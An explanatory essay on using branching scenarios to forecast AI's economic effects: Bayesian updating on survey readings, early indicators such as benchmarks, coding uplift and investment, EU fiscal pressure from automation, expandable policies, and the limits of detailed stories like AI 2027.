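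If errors follow a bell curve on a scale of ratios, a reading of 5 percent is only 0.04 times as likely in the modest scenario as in the substantial one. In the extreme scenario it is 0.58 times as likely. The economist multiplies her earlier odds by these numbers:

- Modest: 60 × 0.04 = 2.4
- Substantial: 20 × 1 = 20
- Extreme: 20 × 0.58 = 11.6

The total is 34, and dividing each result by it gives her new chances. If the survey comes only within a factor of 2 of the truth two thirds of the time, the same reading changes her view much less:

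| Chance of each scenario, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| After a reading of 5 percent from the better survey | 7 | 59 | 34 |
| After a reading of 5 percent from the worse survey | 46 | 28 | 26 |

With the worse survey, she would still think the modest scenario most likely, even though its result was more than twice what that scenario implies. Better measurement would help her more than another forecast would.

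For the same reason, she learns little from muted employment effects in 2026, which Korinek and colleagues consider compatible with both a modest and an extreme path. All three scenarios predict roughly what people observe, so the observation barely changes the odds.

A government that waited for an obvious rise in unemployment to tell which path the economy was on would have little time left to prepare for the extreme one. On that path, cognitive employment is only about 4.5 percent below the no-AI path at the start of 2028, but more than 20 percent below it two years later.

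### Signs that come earlier

Korinek proposed in 2023 that policymakers watch four kinds of indicator: performance tests, investment in AI, adoption, and data on productivity and the labour market. Productivity and labour market data are closest to what people care about, but they usually change last.

**Performance tests** are the most direct evidence of what AI can do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, stood at 161 in the mid-2026 update by the *AI 2027* team and was rising by about 15 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, well ahead of that pace. But nobody knows how many index points correspond to a one-percentage-point increase in the affected share, so the score can't show which of the three curves the economy is on.

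The *AI 2027* team prefers a measure closer to actual work, called coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for mid-2026 is 2, and he expects the excess over 1 to double every five months. He thinks that at an uplift of 20, a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The excess would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so uplift would reach 20 around spring 2028.

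The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lower bound, based on a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. From that start, the excess must double almost nine times, and the date moves to early 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a higher starting uplift, with an average estimate of 4 in April 2026, but people who work for an AI company may overestimate how much AI helps them.

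Investment could be the best early test of the extreme scenario. By the start of 2028, that scenario requires a capital stock about 13 percent above the no-AI path, or roughly $15 trillion of extra machines, buildings and software in the US. The substantial scenario requires about $5 trillion. The $10 trillion difference would be easy to see in the national accounts. If the extra investment doesn't appear, the extreme scenario becomes much less likely, at least in the form used in the 2026 model. If it does appear, it is weaker evidence for the scenario, because investors can build data centres that firms turn out not to need.

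Korinek notes that the computing power used to train the leading models doubled every six months over the decade to 2023. A lasting break in that trend would also be informative, though better algorithms could partly make up for slower growth.

**Adoption** shows whether people use capable systems, and is most useful alongside performance tests. If test scores rise while adoption stalls, the obstacle probably lies in firms, laws or costs that the tests don't measure. If both rise and employment doesn't change, AI may mostly be assisting people, or new tasks may be replacing the old ones.

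### Testing a policy on every branch

Governments can also use branches without deciding which is most likely, by working out how a policy would perform on each one. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, recommends this as a way to find policies that work well across a range of futures. It also considers scenarios without disruption unlikely, but a set that leaves them out can't show how much money a policy would waste if AI changed little.

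*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, by Spencer Bastani and three co-authors, is a worked example for public finances in the EU. Most EU countries tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for healthcare and education out of taxes. If tax rates and other spending as a share of the economy stay the same, the change in the budget deficit, as a share of the economy, is

change in deficit = (1 + c) × change in public-service share − (tax rate on labour − tax rate on capital) × change in labour share

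where c is the tax rate on consumption. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 35 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and automation lowers the labour share by 4.5 points. The government loses 0.2 × 4.5, or 0.9 points of revenue. If public services keep the same share of the economy, the deficit rises by that amount.

In their main scenario, Bastani and his co-authors assume that an extra 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services are automated, and that each automated task initially costs 20 percent less. They then compare two rules for public services. The government either provides as much as people want as they get richer and costs change, or keeps providing the same amount as before.

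| Result for the EU | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, percent | +12 | +14 |
| Change in deficit, points of value added | Almost +1 | −1.5 |

Governments that meet the demand for services end up with larger deficits, even with 12 percent more output. This happens in every scenario the paper considers in which governments meet that demand, including those in which public services automate as fast as private firms. In Slovakia and Greece the deficit grows by over three times as much as in the Netherlands or Luxembourg, mainly because countries differ in how much more they tax labour than capital.

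In the main scenario, a government could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would want 11.3 percent more. Voters would have to accept slower growth in services, pay higher taxes or buy more care and education privately.

The paper's deficit estimates depend heavily on some of its assumptions. If foreigners finance all the new capital, the deficit rises even with services fixed, because part of the income is not taxed. If pensions and other benefits rise only with prices or wages, the saving can more than offset the larger deficit. The model has no unemployment, so it leaves out benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI.

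The formula also gives a rough estimate of how the 2026 model's scenarios would affect the deficit of a country that taxes labour 20 points more heavily than capital. If public services kept their share of the economy, the fall in the labour share would add about 0.1 points to the deficit in the modest scenario, 0.8 in the substantial one and 3 in the extreme one. Taxing labour and capital at the same rate would remove this effect in all three scenarios, but it could discourage investment, which would lower wages in the 2026 model.

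### Measures that can grow

Some policies suit one branch and fail on another. Holding cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would cost about 9 percent of GDP in the extreme scenario and very little in the modest one. Budgeting for the extreme scenario now would probably waste a lot of money, but a government that did nothing might have no way in 2029 to assess claims or pay millions of people.

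Korinek proposes setting up small programmes that can expand, such as a small basic income that the government increases when necessary. Such a programme costs little in a modest scenario, and if an extreme one occurs, the payment system already exists and officials have found most of its faults. He also wants teams of experts to revise the odds of each scenario as evidence comes in.

The trigger for expansion should depend on what the measure does. Payments to people who have lost work can expand when unemployment rises, since they are needed when the losses happen. Training electricians takes years, so a training programme would have to expand when adoption or investment rises, even though some of these expansions would prove unnecessary. A government also needs to know how it would fund these measures, because a falling labour share would shrink the usual tax base as payments rose.

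A politician might object that temporary programmes tend to become permanent. Putting the rules for raising and cutting payments in the same law would help, although a later parliament could change either rule.

### Objections to branching stories

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten developments, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. *AI 2027* has far more than ten. Readers may also remember the bioweapon and forget that the team called the story one of many possible futures.

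Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that concrete claims let people check years later who was right, because unlike vague claims they can be wrong. Their own grading gives this some support. Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021 that correctly anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs. CFG contrasts that scenario, which follows a single path, with sets that have several branches. The 2021 scenario's success is evidence of Kokotajlo's skill, but it is one forecaster's best-known success, so the sample is small and favourable.

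The story's date caused a related misunderstanding. AI Futures Project says 2027 was the year its team thought AGI was most likely to arrive, not their median, the year by which they saw an even chance of it arriving. Someone might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year would be 2027, but the total chance wouldn't pass 50 percent until 2029. Several newspapers compared the team's old most likely year with its newer medians, which made the change in its views look larger than it was. Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, had described it in *Introducing AI 2027* as a fast scenario rather than the team's median estimate.

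Real economies can also switch branches. Suppose the AI-performed share follows the modest curves until the start of 2028, and then both the affected share and the diffusion share rise at the extreme scenario's slopes. By 2030 AI would perform about 16 percent of human work, more than the 12 percent in the substantial scenario. If the economy instead started on the extreme curves and slowed to the substantial slopes in 2028, the figure would be about 19 percent. Economists could therefore measure where the economy is in January 2028, but the slope could still change. Wages can also change direction. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with a burst of automation, wages collapse and later recover.

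Scenario builders can reply that branches are meant to be revised, and that a new reading each year would catch most switches between branches. Revision works better for the 2026 model, where anyone can enter a new slope, than for a story whose ending depends on one meeting in October 2027. A story can include more decisions, but five decisions with two options each would produce 32 endings, far more than anyone would write or read.

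Most possibilities therefore have to be left out, as the UK government's experts accepted when they chose five varied scenarios. Leaving them out does the most harm when people assign probabilities that add up to 100 percent across the few scenarios they have. The economist with the survey reading of 5 percent did this, so she could not conclude that the economy was on a path between two of her scenarios. She could instead keep some probability for paths outside the set, or treat the slope as unknown and use each reading to narrow its range.
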